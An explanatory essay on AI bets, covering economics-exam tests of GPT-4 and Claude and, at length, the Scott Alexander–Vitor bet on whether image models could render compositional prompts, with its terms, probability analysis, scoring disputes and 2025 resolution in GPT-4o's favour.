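Alex Tabarrok, the arbiter in the exam bet, tried two of Landsburg's questions on Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. Marginal Revolution's *Claude 3 Opus Also Fails Steve Landsburg’s Economics Exam* (2024) reports that Claude got both wrong. One was the fruit question with the sellers swapped. The pear was now the right choice, but Claude chose the apple. Tabarrok led it to the correct answer with several rounds of questions, but said this isn't very useful to someone who doesn't already know the answer.

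Landsburg (2024) wrote in *What Aspiring Economists Aren't Being Taught* that the latest version of ChatGPT still could not solve the fruit question that summer. He had also tried the question on many smart lawyers, accountants, entrepreneurs and scientists, and almost all of them failed too, though most of his second-year students could do it. GPT-4 therefore failed a test that most intelligent people without this kind of training also fail.

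There is no known retest of the full exam with a *reasoning model*, one that works through intermediate steps before it answers. A reader commenting on Landsburg's post on The Big Questions asked him to try two, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, but got no reply. A good score on the old questions would now prove little, because Landsburg's answers have been public since 2023. A writer at Econlib found a similar weakness in o1 on a different subject. He faulted it for repeating the claim that the velocity of money, roughly how often a dollar is spent in a year, used to be stable. Many textbooks make this claim, and he thought o1 had probably learned it from them.

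Recent results from neighbouring subjects are better but uneven. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026) reports that law professors gave GPT-5.5 their final exams and graded it on the same curve as their students. GPT-5.5 got seven grades in the A range and a B+. The professors called this good but far short of superhuman, and thought it might be worse by some measures than o3's results a year earlier.

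The same o3 that earned A's in law school did badly on a quiz in social choice theory, the study of voting and other ways to combine people's preferences, which overlaps with economics. In *Social Choice Quiz Results*, Peters (2026) gave each model 25 questions in a single prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 20 right, GPT-5.2 got 12 and o3 got 8. Peters noted that this format also tests stamina, so the scores may understate what the models could do one question at a time. Still, the contrast between o3's results is a reason not to assume that a good grade on one exam will carry over to another.

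### GPT-4's economics in 2023

GPT-4's A's overstated its skill in economics, though they were a fair measure of how it would do in the bet, which concerned only Caplan's exams. In the spring of 2023, GPT-4 could explain standard results, report what well-known economists had argued, and do a short calculation when the question made clear what to calculate. But it was unreliable when a familiar conclusion didn't fit the case.

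GPT-4 showed a related weakness on Caplan's car mechanics question, which came from an exam it passed. Its answer rejected the claim that wages would "definitely" rise, but a reader of Bet On It found that it answered correctly when he changed the word to "almost certainly" or asked for an answer according to classical economics. As with the fruit question, GPT-4 could do the economics once the wording indicated the right approach.

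Under Landsburg's questions and marking, Barnett would have been far from winning in 2023. He still offered Landsburg even odds, in a comment on The Big Questions, that before 2028 an AI would be able to get an A on Landsburg's exams more than 75 percent of the time. Landsburg didn't take the bet. He replied that he was close to agnostic about what AI would be able to do in 2028, but had learned quite a bit that week about what it couldn't do in 2023.

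## What did Scott Alexander and Vitor bet on, and why was it thought hard?

Ten months before Landsburg turned down Barnett's offer, Vitor challenged Scott Alexander to a bet after reading about Alexander's struggles with DALL-E 2.

Astral Codex Ten's *A Guide To Asking Robots To Design Stained Glass Windows*, from late spring 2022, describes Alexander's plan for a twelve-part window on the virtues of rationality, printed on film and stuck to the glass. The artists he asked had balked, so he borrowed a friend's access to DALL-E 2. Simple subjects came out well. The easiest was Charles Darwin studying finches, although a commenter noticed that in one picture Darwin was studying a book, with a finch underneath.

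The pictures began to go wrong when Alexander asked for things that rarely appear in stained glass. The astronomer Tycho Brahe kept a pet moose, but when Alexander added the moose, the stained glass became an object in the scene instead of the style of the picture, and Brahe began to look like Santa Claus. When Alexander asked for a reindeer instead, Brahe was dressed in red and the reindeer was flying. To represent the virtue of scholarship, Alexander wanted Alexandra Elbakyan, who founded the research-paper site Sci-Hub, in a library with the site's mascot, a raven with a key in its mouth. The pictures showed a Goth in a library with a window, and none showed any attempt to put the key in the raven's mouth.

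Alexander concluded that DALL-E 2 couldn't separate styles from subjects and that every object in a scene affected everything else in it. Researchers call the missing skill *compositionality*, which means getting the parts of a description and the relations between them right. He guessed that a slightly better language model would solve most of these problems, and expected them to go away with "a few months of future research".

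### What Alexander, Vitor and Marcus thought

Vitor replied that the failures were "the very heart of the issue", because following such a prompt required an internal model of the world. He called the problem *AI-complete*, meaning as hard as building a general intelligence. He also reminded Alexander of Alexander's 2020 forecast that language models with 100 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) were about two years away. Alexander answered that he hadn't meant it precisely and that models with 10 trillion already existed. Vitor checked and reported that those models had a different design, which inflated the count, so Alexander's forecast already looked too optimistic before the bet.

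Alexander based his case mostly on the record of language models. In *My Bet*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June 2022, he took his examples from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had published lists of simple questions that OpenAI's models got wrong. When Alexander tested a recent version of GPT-3 on nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, it got between five and seven right. He gave it 4.5 points on six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. From this he predicted that within a year or two OpenAI would release a DALL-E 3 that was "a lot bigger but otherwise basically no different" and solved all these problems.

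Ernest Davis, who worked with Marcus on the lists, pointed out that Alexander had tested the new model only on questions the old models got wrong, so he couldn't see whether it had become worse at anything. These models also answer partly at random, so even an unchanged model would probably get some of its old failures right on a second try. Alexander's scores are high enough to suggest real progress, but they overstate it.

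In *Horse rides astronaut*, Marcus discussed Google's Imagen, which drew an astronaut on a horse when asked for a horse riding an astronaut. A Google scientist then got the right picture by specifying that the horse was on the astronaut's back or shoulders. Marcus inferred that Imagen could draw the scene and that the fault lay in how it connected the words to the picture. He thought AI needed a system that works out the meaning of a sentence from its parts and its grammar, and "no one yet knows how to build" one.

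In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus later accepted that newer models got more questions right, but saw "zero qualitative change" because they still had no model of the world. He offered Alexander a different bet, that he and Davis would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day of getting access to GPT-4. Alexander turned this down in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he agreed that they would. He wrote that his main claim was only that the next update would fix certain minor problems with DALL-E.

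Alexander and Marcus disagreed about *scaling*, which means improving models by adding computing power, data and parameters while keeping the same basic method. Alexander thought that a big enough pattern-matcher might learn to model the world by itself, though he was "close to 50-50" on it. He had tried Marcus's questions on a five-year-old, who got 73 percent right against GPT-3's 63 percent, and he asked whether she had a world model. One child is weak evidence, but the comparison shows that silly mistakes don't necessarily mean that some special faculty is missing. Alexander put a 40 percent chance on AGI arriving without another paradigm shift. In his next essay, *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus answered "Probably so."

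Alexander and Marcus were both unsure about this larger question, and their views were not very far apart. Vitor had the boldest position, because he thought that even the narrow problem required general intelligence. Marcus never predicted that image models would still fail five particular prompts in 2025. In a comment at Astral Codex Ten that year, he said his main claim in 2022 had been that more training data alone would not solve hallucinations and reasoning. But Marcus (2022), in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?*, called compositionality "the touchstone for AI" and explained that it was what he mostly had in mind when he said that AI had hit a wall.

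### Why DALL-E 2 put the lipstick on the astronaut

An image model needs a *text encoder*, which turns the written prompt into numbers that guide the picture. DALL-E 2 relied on CLIP, an earlier OpenAI model that learned by matching captions with pictures. CLIP turns each caption and each picture into a list of numbers. Training on batches of captioned pictures adjusts CLIP until each picture's numbers are close to those of its own caption and far from those of the other captions in the batch.

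Suppose one caption in the batch is "a dog chasing a boy on a beach". Probably no other picture in the batch has a dog, a boy and a beach, so CLIP can find the right one just by checking for these three things. It would have to distinguish who is chasing whom only if the batch also contained a picture of a boy chasing a dog on a beach, which seldom happens. A reader commenting on an essay by Marcus (2022) explained that CLIP can usually succeed by treating a caption as a *bag of words*, a collection without any order, and added that it would be shocking if a model trained this way could understand compositional descriptions.

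Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, explain how DALL-E 2 uses these numbers. One component reads the caption y and produces z, the CLIP numbers of a picture that might go with it. Another component, the decoder, draws the picture x. The probability of getting a particular picture from a caption is

P(x | y) = P(x | z, y) × P(z | y).

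If z records that there is an astronaut, a fox and some lipstick, but not who is wearing the lipstick, the decoder has to fill in the rest based on what it learned from ordinary pictures, in which only people wear lipstick. DALL-E 2's pictures of this scene fit this explanation. According to Alexander's later account in Astral Codex Ten, they mostly had the right objects, but in whatever arrangement seemed most plausible, so the astronaut wore the lipstick. One picture showed a cross between a fox and an astronaut.

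The caption y also appears in the decoder's term, P(x | z, y), because Ramesh and colleagues let the decoder read the caption directly. They hoped it would pick up what CLIP had missed, such as which property belongs to which object, but found that this helped little. DALL-E 2 was even worse at matching properties to objects than GLIDE, an older OpenAI model whose text encoder was trained together with the image generator. OpenAI's researchers had documented this weakness before Alexander ran into it.

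Later work supports the diagnosis. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2023) reports that CLIP could recognise properties of objects in simple artificial pictures, but did no better than chance at telling which object had which property. *StyleGAN-T* (2023) describes another image model that used CLIP and had the same problem, and suggests that a larger language model would probably fix it. *Adaptive Auxiliary Prompt Blending for Target-Faithful Diffusion Generation* (2026) still uses CLIP and lists the problem as a limitation of its method.

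Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, took Imagen's text encoder from a different kind of model. T5-XXL is a language model trained only on text, and on far more of it than any collection of captions contains. Word order matters much more in this kind of training, since a model can't produce grammatical sentences without keeping track of it. Imagen also gives its image generator a sequence of encodings for the prompt, which it can use while generating the image.

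The Google team found that enlarging the text encoder improved the pictures much more than enlarging the image generator. Two text encoders, CLIP and T5-XXL, did about equally well on simple captions. On DrawBench, a set of 200 harder prompts that includes some from Marcus and his co-authors, human raters preferred the pictures made with T5-XXL. But the raters only chose the better of two sets of pictures, so the results don't show how often Imagen got a prompt completely right.

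This was good evidence for Alexander's guess about a slightly better language model. Google had announced Imagen in May 2022, before he and Vitor agreed on terms, and one of his readers had already remarked that it seemed much better at attaching adjectives to the right nouns. But Google had not released the model, so neither bettor could try it.

Marcus saw no principled reason to think Imagen differed from DALL-E 2 in the way that mattered. Both represent a prompt as a string of words, and neither has a step that works out the prompt's grammatical structure. He was right that nobody had built in such a step, but he gave too little weight to how the encoders had learned. The reader who explained CLIP's training also argued that a language model can represent grammatical structure internally without anyone building it in. Still, Imagen was far from reliable. When a Berkeley laboratory asked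 it for a red cone on a grey cube on a blue cylinder, with a green cube nearby, the grey cube was missing and the cone sat on a blue cube.

More systematic tests of DALL-E 2 also gave the sceptics good reason for doubt. In a 2022 experiment, fewer than 40 percent of participants thought that its pictures matched simple prompts with relations such as "on", "near" or "in". *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) reports this result and repeats the experiment with DALL-E 3, for which the figures are above 80 percent. In October 2022, Leivada, Murphy and Marcus tested DALL-E 2 on eight grammatical phenomena, including word order, passives and negation, and found that it did not reliably capture them (*DALL-E 2 Fails to Reliably Capture Common Syntactic Processes*).

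### The terms

Alexander first offered $100 that, before 2025, an AI could make a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with the raven and its key. Vitor took some time to consider whether this captured the disagreement. He then accepted the idea of a bet, but asked for success on three out of five prompts of similar complexity, which would cover different subjects and combine their parts in different ways. Alexander wrote the prompts:

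| Style | Scene | Details that are easy to misplace |
|---|---|---|
| Stained glass | A woman in a library | The raven is on her shoulder and the key is in its mouth |
| Oil painting | A man in a factory, looking at a cat | The cat is wearing the top hat |
| Digital art | A child riding a llama through a desert | The bell is on the llama's tail |
| 3D render | An astronaut in space, holding a fox | The fox is wearing the lipstick |
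| Pixel art | A farmer in a cathedral | The farmer is holding a basketball, which is red |

On 1 June 2025, the best image model available would produce ten pictures for each prompt. A prompt counted as a success if at least one of its pictures was "correct in every particular", and Alexander needed three successes to win. He would announce the result on his blog.

Alexander could decide which model was the best. Gwern Branwen would judge any disagreement, with Cassander as a backup. If neither bettor could access the best model, they would look at its maker's public demonstrations. If these didn't settle the bet, nobody would pay.

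Most of the prompts ask for something that seldom appears in pictures, so a model that defaults to the most common arrangement will get them wrong. In June 2022, DALL-E 2 got none of the five right. It came closest with the farmer prompt, but Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* counts that image as a failure because the farmer was standing in front of the cathedral.

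The prompts are also ambiguous. A reader asked whether a picture would count if the man wore the top hat, the astronaut wore the lipstick or the child had a tail, all of which the grammar arguably allows. The terms don't cover this, and counting such pictures could have changed the result, because DALL-E 2 could already put lipstick on an astronaut. Alexander evidently meant the reading in the table, and the bettors left doubtful cases to Gwern.

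Alexander gave the amount as $100 in his first offer and in the final terms, and he asked Vitor for $100 in 2025. Surge AI, a company that supplies human ratings of AI output, reported in 2022 that Alexander stood to win $3,000, which looks like a mistake. It gave no source, and nothing either bettor published explains the figure.

The original terms don't include a rule that robots could replace humans. Alexander made that change to the prompts later in 2022, because Imagen would not draw humans, and at the time he called it a demand that was "not-in-the-original-bet". In 2025 he wrote that "we agreed" on it. But Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*, from summer 2025, reports Vitor's complaint that Alexander had slightly shifted the terms to deal with the models' limitations, without consulting him. Alexander accepted the criticism and apologised. He had probably made the change by himself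 and later remembered it as an agreement. It didn't affect the 2025 ruling in his favour, because image models could draw people by then.

### Ten tries at each prompt

"Correct in every particular" sounds strict, but ten tries at each prompt make it much less so. Suppose that a model gets a fraction r of its pictures completely right. The chance that at least one of ten is right is

s = 1 − (1 − r)¹⁰.

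If r is 10 percent, s is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. Alexander needed three, four or five successes out of five. If the prompts are independent and equally hard, the chance of that is

10s³(1 − s)² + 5s⁴(1 − s) + s⁵,

which comes to about 77 percent. A model that got nine pictures out of ten wrong would therefore probably have won him the bet.

| Pictures that are right | Chance of success on a prompt, with ten tries | Chance that Alexander wins | Chance that he wins with one try per prompt |
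|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 5% | Under 0.1% |
| 5% | 40% | 32% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% | 1% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% | 6% |
| 50% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 50% |

A model allowed one try per prompt would have to get half its pictures right to give Alexander an even chance. With ten tries, it would need to get only about one in fifteen right. If a prompt has five details and the model gets each right independently, it reaches that rate by getting each detail right 58 percent of the time (0.58⁵ ≈ 0.066).

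Vitor's request for five prompts may also have hurt his chances. If a model has a 65 percent chance of passing each prompt, requiring three passes out of five raises Alexander's chance of winning from 65 to 77 percent. Using five prompts would have helped Vitor only if the model was more likely to fail a prompt than to pass it. He may well have expected that, but he also had a better reason to ask for five, because a single prompt would have been a poor test of his claim.

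Real prompts aren't equally hard, and this can lower Alexander's chances. Suppose a model always fails two of the five prompts and gets one picture in six right on the others. It still gets 10 percent of its pictures right overall, but it now has to succeed on all three of the others, and Alexander's chance falls to about 59 percent. The ten pictures for a prompt also aren't fully independent. If a model always misreads a prompt in the same way, extra tries help little.

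Marcus had already used a similar test. In April 2022, *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2* (Marcus, Davis and Aaronson, 2022) examined ten pictures for each of 14 prompts. Five prompts produced at least one fully correct picture, and none produced ten. If the prompts in the bet had been equally hard, DALL-E 2 would have had a 36 percent chance of passing each one, and about a 25 percent chance of winning the bet for Alexander on the day he made it. DALL-E 2 failed all five of the bet's prompts, which would have had only about an 11 percent chance of happening, so those prompts were probably harder, though five are too few to be sure.

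By September, Marcus was objecting to the ten tries. He wrote that Alexander was "stacking the deck", since no school pupil gets ten tries at every exam question. The rule makes more sense as a test of usefulness, because somebody who wants a window design needs only one good picture out of the ten. In an email that Marcus quoted, Davis had similarly said that getting what you want eventually is fine when a person is there to choose, but isn't enough for reliable AI. Vitor's claim was about whether models could understand a prompt at all, and the share of pictures that were right would have been a better measure of that than the best picture.

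Vitor came to agree, writing in a comment on Marcus's September essay that the bet was too generous to Alexander because "by taking only the best sample, the AI's job is made too easy". He had noticed this shortly after making the bet, but didn't think it was a reason to pull out. He saw the bet as a way for people to state their intuitions so that events could prove them wrong, and to make it harder to change the criteria afterwards. He had never expected it to settle the question scientifically.

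## Who won the image bet, and when?

Alexander won the bet after three years, though he had first claimed victory after three months. Between June 2022 and June 2025, people ran the five prompts through at least eight image models. Three passes out of five were enough to win. The scores depended on the scorer as well as the model.

| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
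| September 2022 | Stable Diffusion | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | PARTI | 2 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 (later withdrawn) | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 | Surge AI, ten raters |
| January 2024 | Midjourney | 0 | Surge AI, five raters |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI, five raters |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 4 | A forum user |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
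| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander, with Gwern's agreement |

### Alexander's claim for Imagen

Alexander had no access to Google's models, so he asked around, and a reader who worked at Google got permission to run his prompts. He published the results on Astral Codex Ten in September 2022. DALL-E 2 and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion passed none of the prompts. PARTI, a second Google model, passed two. It got a third prompt right in its eleventh picture, but Alexander didn't count it because the limit was ten. He judged that Imagen had passed the cat, llama and basketball prompts, and announced that he had won.

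Google had announced Imagen before the bet began, so Alexander thought the model could probably have passed on the day he and Vitor agreed on the terms. By his account, he needed the three months only to find someone to run the prompts.

Alexander counted three passes only by judging generously. Imagen did not generate people, so he had replaced them with robots, though the fox prompt apparently kept its astronaut. The other four prompts specified a woman, a man, a child and a farmer, so on a literal reading Imagen failed all four, whatever the other details. It also failed the fox prompt, so its literal score was zero.

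Even with robots allowed, two of the three passes were doubtful. In one, the farmer was a robot in a little hat. Alexander argued that asking for a robot had made the farmer harder to draw, and gave Imagen the benefit of the doubt. The picture also showed little sign of a cathedral, and the ball was more orange than red. In the other, even the best picture had an object by the llama's tail that looked more like a globe than a bell.

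### Surge AI's check

Many of Alexander's readers told him he had scored Imagen too generously. Edwin Chen of Surge AI then ran several tests in which his company's raters, who judge AI output for a living, assessed the pictures.

In one test, raters saw pictures without their prompts and guessed each prompt. Nobody mentioned lipstick on the fox. They placed the llama's bell around its neck or on its snout, and the raven on the robot's head rather than its shoulder. They described the farmer as a robot with an orange ball, and one of them added a sword, but nobody mentioned a cathedral.

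In the main test, ten raters judged whether each picture accurately matched its prompt. Nine accepted one of the cat pictures, and seven accepted each of two others. They split five to five on the best llama picture and rejected the rest. None accepted a fox picture or thought any of the robots looked like a farmer.

Surge AI concluded that only the cat prompt had clearly passed. This depends on how many raters have to agree, which the terms of the bet didn't specify. Imagen passes two prompts, the cat and the llama, if half the raters are enough, and none if all ten have to agree, which might be a fairer reading of "correct in every particular". Under any sensible rule, it falls short of the three passes Alexander needed.

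The first two tests also gave different results for the cat. Raters who had to guess the prompt thought the robot and the cat were on a stage or a countertop, and nobody noticed a factory. Most raters who had the prompt accepted that the setting was a factory. People who know what a picture is supposed to show are apparently more willing to see it. Chen's company admitted making the same mistake with the fox, which was standing on the astronaut's hand, not held in it. Alexander had written the prompts, so he was probably the person most likely to see what he expected.

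Surge AI seems to have used the pictures on Alexander's blog for its check, and it acknowledged that a sharper version might have shown some lipstick.

In another test, 20 raters compared pictures from Imagen and DALL-E 2 on a five-point scale, without knowing which model had made each picture. They preferred Imagen on the raven, the llama and the cat, and DALL-E 2 on the fox and the farmer. The cat result was close because the raters disagreed about whether the cat or the robot should wear the hat. Some of DALL-E 2's foxes did have lipstick. The raters judged whole sets of pictures, including their style, while the bet counted only the best picture. Still, they saw a much smaller difference between the models than Alexander did when he gave DALL-E 2 zero and Imagen three.

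### Marcus's objections and the withdrawal

Marcus wrote his criticism before the claim collapsed, and allowed that Alexander "may have won his bet". His complaint was that a win would mean little. Five coin flips come up all heads once in 32 tries by luck alone, so five prompts are a weak test, and three passes are weaker still. Alexander had also tried several models and announced the best result. (Marcus counted five models, but Alexander had forgotten to test one of them.)

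Marcus thought Alexander should have looked at *Winoground*, a benchmark for measuring compositionality. In each test, a model must match two pictures with two captions that contain the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". People got about 90 percent right, and none of the models in the original study did much better than chance. The study's lead author, Tristan Thrush, had offered to help Google test Imagen on the benchmark, but got no answer in almost four months.

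Trying several models does make a lucky pass more likely. DALL-E 2's record on Marcus's prompts in April 2022 implied about a 25 percent chance of passing a test like Alexander's, if its prompts were no harder. If four unrelated models each had that chance, at least one would pass 68 percent of the time (1 − 0.75⁴). But the terms let Alexander choose the model, so a lucky pass would still have won him the bet. Marcus's statistics limit what anyone could conclude from a win, but they don't affect who won. Winoground would have been a better test of what Marcus cared about, although it measures whether a model can match pictures to words, and Vitor had bet on whether a model could draw pictures from words.

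Marcus also suggested that Google had given a friendly writer exclusive access as a publicity stunt. Alexander, in *Open Thread 242*, replied that any fault was entirely his own and that Google had only responded to an amateur's request. Google had sent him ten pictures for each prompt, of which he had shown four, and he didn't think the other six changed much. He stood by his claim that Imagen was "some evidence" that scaling and ordinary progress could improve compositionality, but agreed that Marcus had made useful points about how confident to be after five examples.

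Chen's raters influenced the outcome more than Marcus did. *Edwin Chen*, a page in an unofficial archive of the blog, reproduces the notice in which Alexander withdrew his claim. Alexander wrote that most people thought one or two of the prompts matched, not the three he had counted. He added the claim to his public list of mistakes, apologised to "Vitor and others", and promised to return to the bet in or before 2025.

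### DALL-E 3 in January 2024

One question in the forecasting contest for 2023 on Alexander's blog was whether any model would win the bet by the end of that year, with Chen as the judge. Alexander later recalled that prediction market users had put the chance at 62 percent. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a forecast of 90 percent from 85 people. The two figures may come from different sites or dates.

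To settle the question, Surge AI collected ten pictures per prompt from DALL-E 3 and ten from Midjourney, a rival model, and had five raters judge each picture. None of Midjourney's 50 pictures were correct. DALL-E 3 passed two prompts, one short of the three needed to win the bet. Nine of its ten cat pictures were correct, but only two of its farmer pictures were, mostly because the basketballs were too orange. It never put the bell on the llama's tail or the key in the raven's mouth.

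The result for the fox prompt was close. In one picture the fox wore lipstick but seemed to float in front of the astronaut, and in another the astronaut held the fox but the lipstick was doubtful. The company expected arguments about these two pictures, so it asked people who write image prompts for a living to describe them. They described the first fox as floating and thought the second had its tongue out or a cherry in its mouth, so each picture got one detail right and missed the other.

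The descriptions are good evidence for Chen's ruling, because the writers hadn't seen the prompt and had no reason to look for lipstick. Some forecasters were furious. One wrote "Are you kidding me?" and another insulted Chen, but their anger doesn't show that he was unfair.

DALL-E 3's score also shows how much the differences between prompts mattered. It got 11 of its 50 pictures right, or 22 percent. If the prompts had been equally hard, a model with that success rate would have won the bet about 99 percent of the time. DALL-E 3 fell short because nine of its 11 correct pictures were for the cat prompt. Ten tries were enough for the farmer prompt, where it was right once in five pictures, but extra tries didn't help on prompts where it made the same mistake every time.

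This does not necessarily conflict with the 2025 experiment in which more than 80 percent of participants thought that DALL-E 3's pictures matched simple prompts, because each of those prompts tested a single relation. If a model gets each detail right 80 percent of the time, it gets five details right together only about 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵), which is not so far from 22 percent.

The result also counted against Alexander's reasoning. He had predicted that a bigger DALL-E 3 would solve all these problems within a year or two. DALL-E 3 came out within that period but failed three of the five prompts.

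### Imagen 3 in December 2024

By late 2024, Alexander had probably won in substance. A reader told him that a Google model had passed in September, but hadn't posted the pictures and couldn't remember all the details. In December a forum user ran the prompts through Imagen 3, a later version of Google's model, and gave it four out of five. Alexander gave what were apparently the same pictures three out of five.

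Both men judged the raven picture a failure. The forum user objected to several mistakes in the arrangement, and Alexander objected that it wasn't stained glass. They disagreed only about the fox, which Alexander thought still had no lipstick.

Either score would have won the bet, but only narrowly. The forum user worried that Chen, a strict grader, might again decide that the basketball wasn't red enough, which would have left Imagen 3 with three passes by the forum user's count and two by Alexander's. But the forum user had looked at no more than four pictures for each prompt, and Google's safety filter had blocked some of those. Imagen 3 might have done better with all ten tries.

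Alexander tried to reach Chen for a ruling and got no reply, so he decided to wait. He lost nothing by waiting, because the terms had set the test for 1 June 2025.

### The ruling of June 2025

On the day of the deadline, a reader produced pictures for all five prompts with GPT-4o. Alexander scored them five out of five and published them on Astral Codex Ten in early July, adding that each was a first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had "clearly won". He was willing to call the basketball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint that would make a red ball look orange.

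| Prompt | Imagen, 2022 (Surge AI) | DALL-E 3, January 2024 (Surge AI) | Imagen 3, December 2024 (Alexander) | GPT-4o, June 2025 (Alexander) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat in a top hat | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Farmer with a red basketball | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Llama with a bell on its tail | Raters split | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Fox in lipstick | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Raven with a key in its mouth | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |

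Readers still objected to details in the images. Several thought the ball was plainly orange. One noticed that the dark lines in the stained glass, which represent the metal strips between panes, often stopped without joining another line. Another thought the factory looked more like an old boiler room. These complaints are reasonable under a rule as strict as "correct in every particular", but Alexander could have lost any two prompts and still won. If a critic had rejected three, GPT-4o would still have had nine more tries at each.

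Five correct pictures in five tries is also much better than the bet required. A model that got 55 percent of its pictures right would get five in a row only about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05), so GPT-4o's true rate on these prompts was probably higher. A rate of about 7 percent would have given Alexander an even chance of winning. He came to agree with the earlier judges, writing that they had been right to dismiss the older models, which had got some of the prompts right by coincidence.

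The prompts had been public for three years, and some readers wondered whether GPT-4o had trained on them. Marcus (2025) raised the same worry in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*. He accepted that Alexander had won, but called it "a stupid bet", because a company can always create extra training data to fix a known failure. If that happened, GPT-4o might have learned to draw a fox in lipstick without getting better at other strange scenes.

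Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten that GPT-4o did just as well on new prompts of about the same difficulty. One of the doubters suggested a deep-sea diver holding a rabbit that wears eyeshadow, and found the picture convincing. Another reader tried slightly altered versions of two prompts that Marcus had used against Imagen and DALL-E 2 in 2022. GPT-4o stacked the coloured blocks correctly and put a horse on a cowboy's back. It also succeeded when Marcus asked for a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. These are only a few cases, and outsiders cannot inspect OpenAI's training data, but contamination is unlikely to explain the five passes.

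### Vitor's concession

Vitor conceded in a comment under Alexander's announcement. He thought he had been too pessimistic, "but not by a lot", and that the examples had been a bit too easy. He added that he would have won if the deadline had been two years instead of three. He was probably right, since the bet would then have ended in June 2024, five months after DALL-E 3's two passes and a few months before anyone claimed a Google model had passed.

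Vitor kept his main argument, that compositionality was one of the main struggles for current AI, and gave an example from text. He had asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to add a small feature to a program. Claude explained its changes clearly, but the program it returned was about half as long as the original and didn't run. Vitor thought that Claude could do the hard part, the coding, but had lost track of the easier instruction to leave everything else as it was.

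Most of Vitor's comment was about how Alexander had treated him. In September 2022 he woke up to hundreds of comments discussing the bet as if it were over, although Alexander had never asked whether he agreed. He felt he had been "just a prop" for the blog, and wrote that Alexander had apologised to several famous people but never to him. The withdrawal notice does mention Vitor by name, so he may have missed it or felt that a few words in a public notice were not enough. The apology Alexander published on Astral Codex Ten also covered his announcements, all made without consulting Vitor.

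Neither Vitor's comment nor Alexander's apology mentioned the $100, so it isn't clear whether Vitor paid.

### How GPT-4o draws a picture

DALL-E 2, Imagen and most of the other models in the tables use *diffusion*. In training, the model learns to remove varying amounts of random noise spread over captioned pictures. To draw something new, it starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps, each guided by the encoded prompt. When ChatGPT used DALL-E 3, a language model rewrote the user's request as a fuller prompt and passed it to the separate image model. If the rewritten prompt or its encoding lost the detail of who was wearing the lipstick, the image model could not recover it.

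OpenAI has published little about GPT-4o's method, but people who follow image models generally think that it works more like a language model writing a sentence. The model that reads the prompt also produces the picture, one small piece at a time. The pieces are called *tokens*. If y is the prompt and x₁ to xₙ are the tokens, the probability of a particular picture is

P(x₁, …, xₙ | y) = P(x₁ | y) × P(x₂ | y, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | y, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

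Each piece therefore depends on the whole prompt and on everything the model has drawn so far. When GPT-4o draws the fox's mouth, it can use both the words "a fox wearing lipstick" and the astronaut's bare face above it. One frequent user noticed that the pictures appear from the top down, which fits this account.

The new method may explain why GPT-4o did so much better than DALL-E 3, but it can't have been essential for winning the bet, because Imagen 3 uses diffusion and had passed three or four of the prompts six months earlier. Readers disagreed about Flux, a 2024 diffusion model with the same kind of text encoder as the original Imagen. One reported that it drew a much longer prompt perfectly on the first try, and another that it failed almost all of the bet's five prompts.

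GPT-4o also had a far stronger language model than DALL-E 2, and Alexander had thought in 2022 that a better language model was what was missing. He was right about the direction, but the improvement was much greater than the "slightly better" he had expected, and it took three years instead of a few months. It is hard to tell from outside OpenAI how much of the gain came from the language model and how much from the new method of generating images.

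### What GPT-4o still got wrong

Alexander ended his announcement with a prompt that GPT-4o failed. He asked for a fox wearing lipstick, with a red basketball under one arm, reading a newspaper whose headline announced that Alexander had won his bet. He also asked for a raven with a key in its mouth, perched on the fox's shoulder. GPT-4o drew the raven on something like a shoulder, but almost an arm's length from the fox's neck.

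Alexander compared this to a person who hears a long instruction once and tries to keep it all in mind. He admitted he couldn't prove it, and that the comparison is imperfect because the model has access to the prompt the whole time. He expected the problem to go away once a model could draw part of a picture, check it against the prompt and then continue. One reader got a much better picture just by having ChatGPT rewrite the prompt first.

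A simpler explanation may be that long prompts give a model more chances to make a mistake. A model that gets each detail right 95 percent of the time will get every detail right in 77 percent of prompts with five details, 60 percent with ten and 36 percent with 20. The fox prompt has about ten, so one failure like Alexander's is not surprising, even from a model that is very good at single details.

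Marcus found failures that are harder to explain by prompt length. He asked GPT-4o to line up five characters on a stage in a set order: a person with one arm, a dog with five legs, a three-headed bear, a child holding a donkey, and a doctor holding a bicycle without wheels. GPT-4o failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel. This prompt also has about ten details, and a model with a 60 percent chance of success would fail four times in a row only about 3 percent of the time. So some of these details must be much harder than the ones in the bet.

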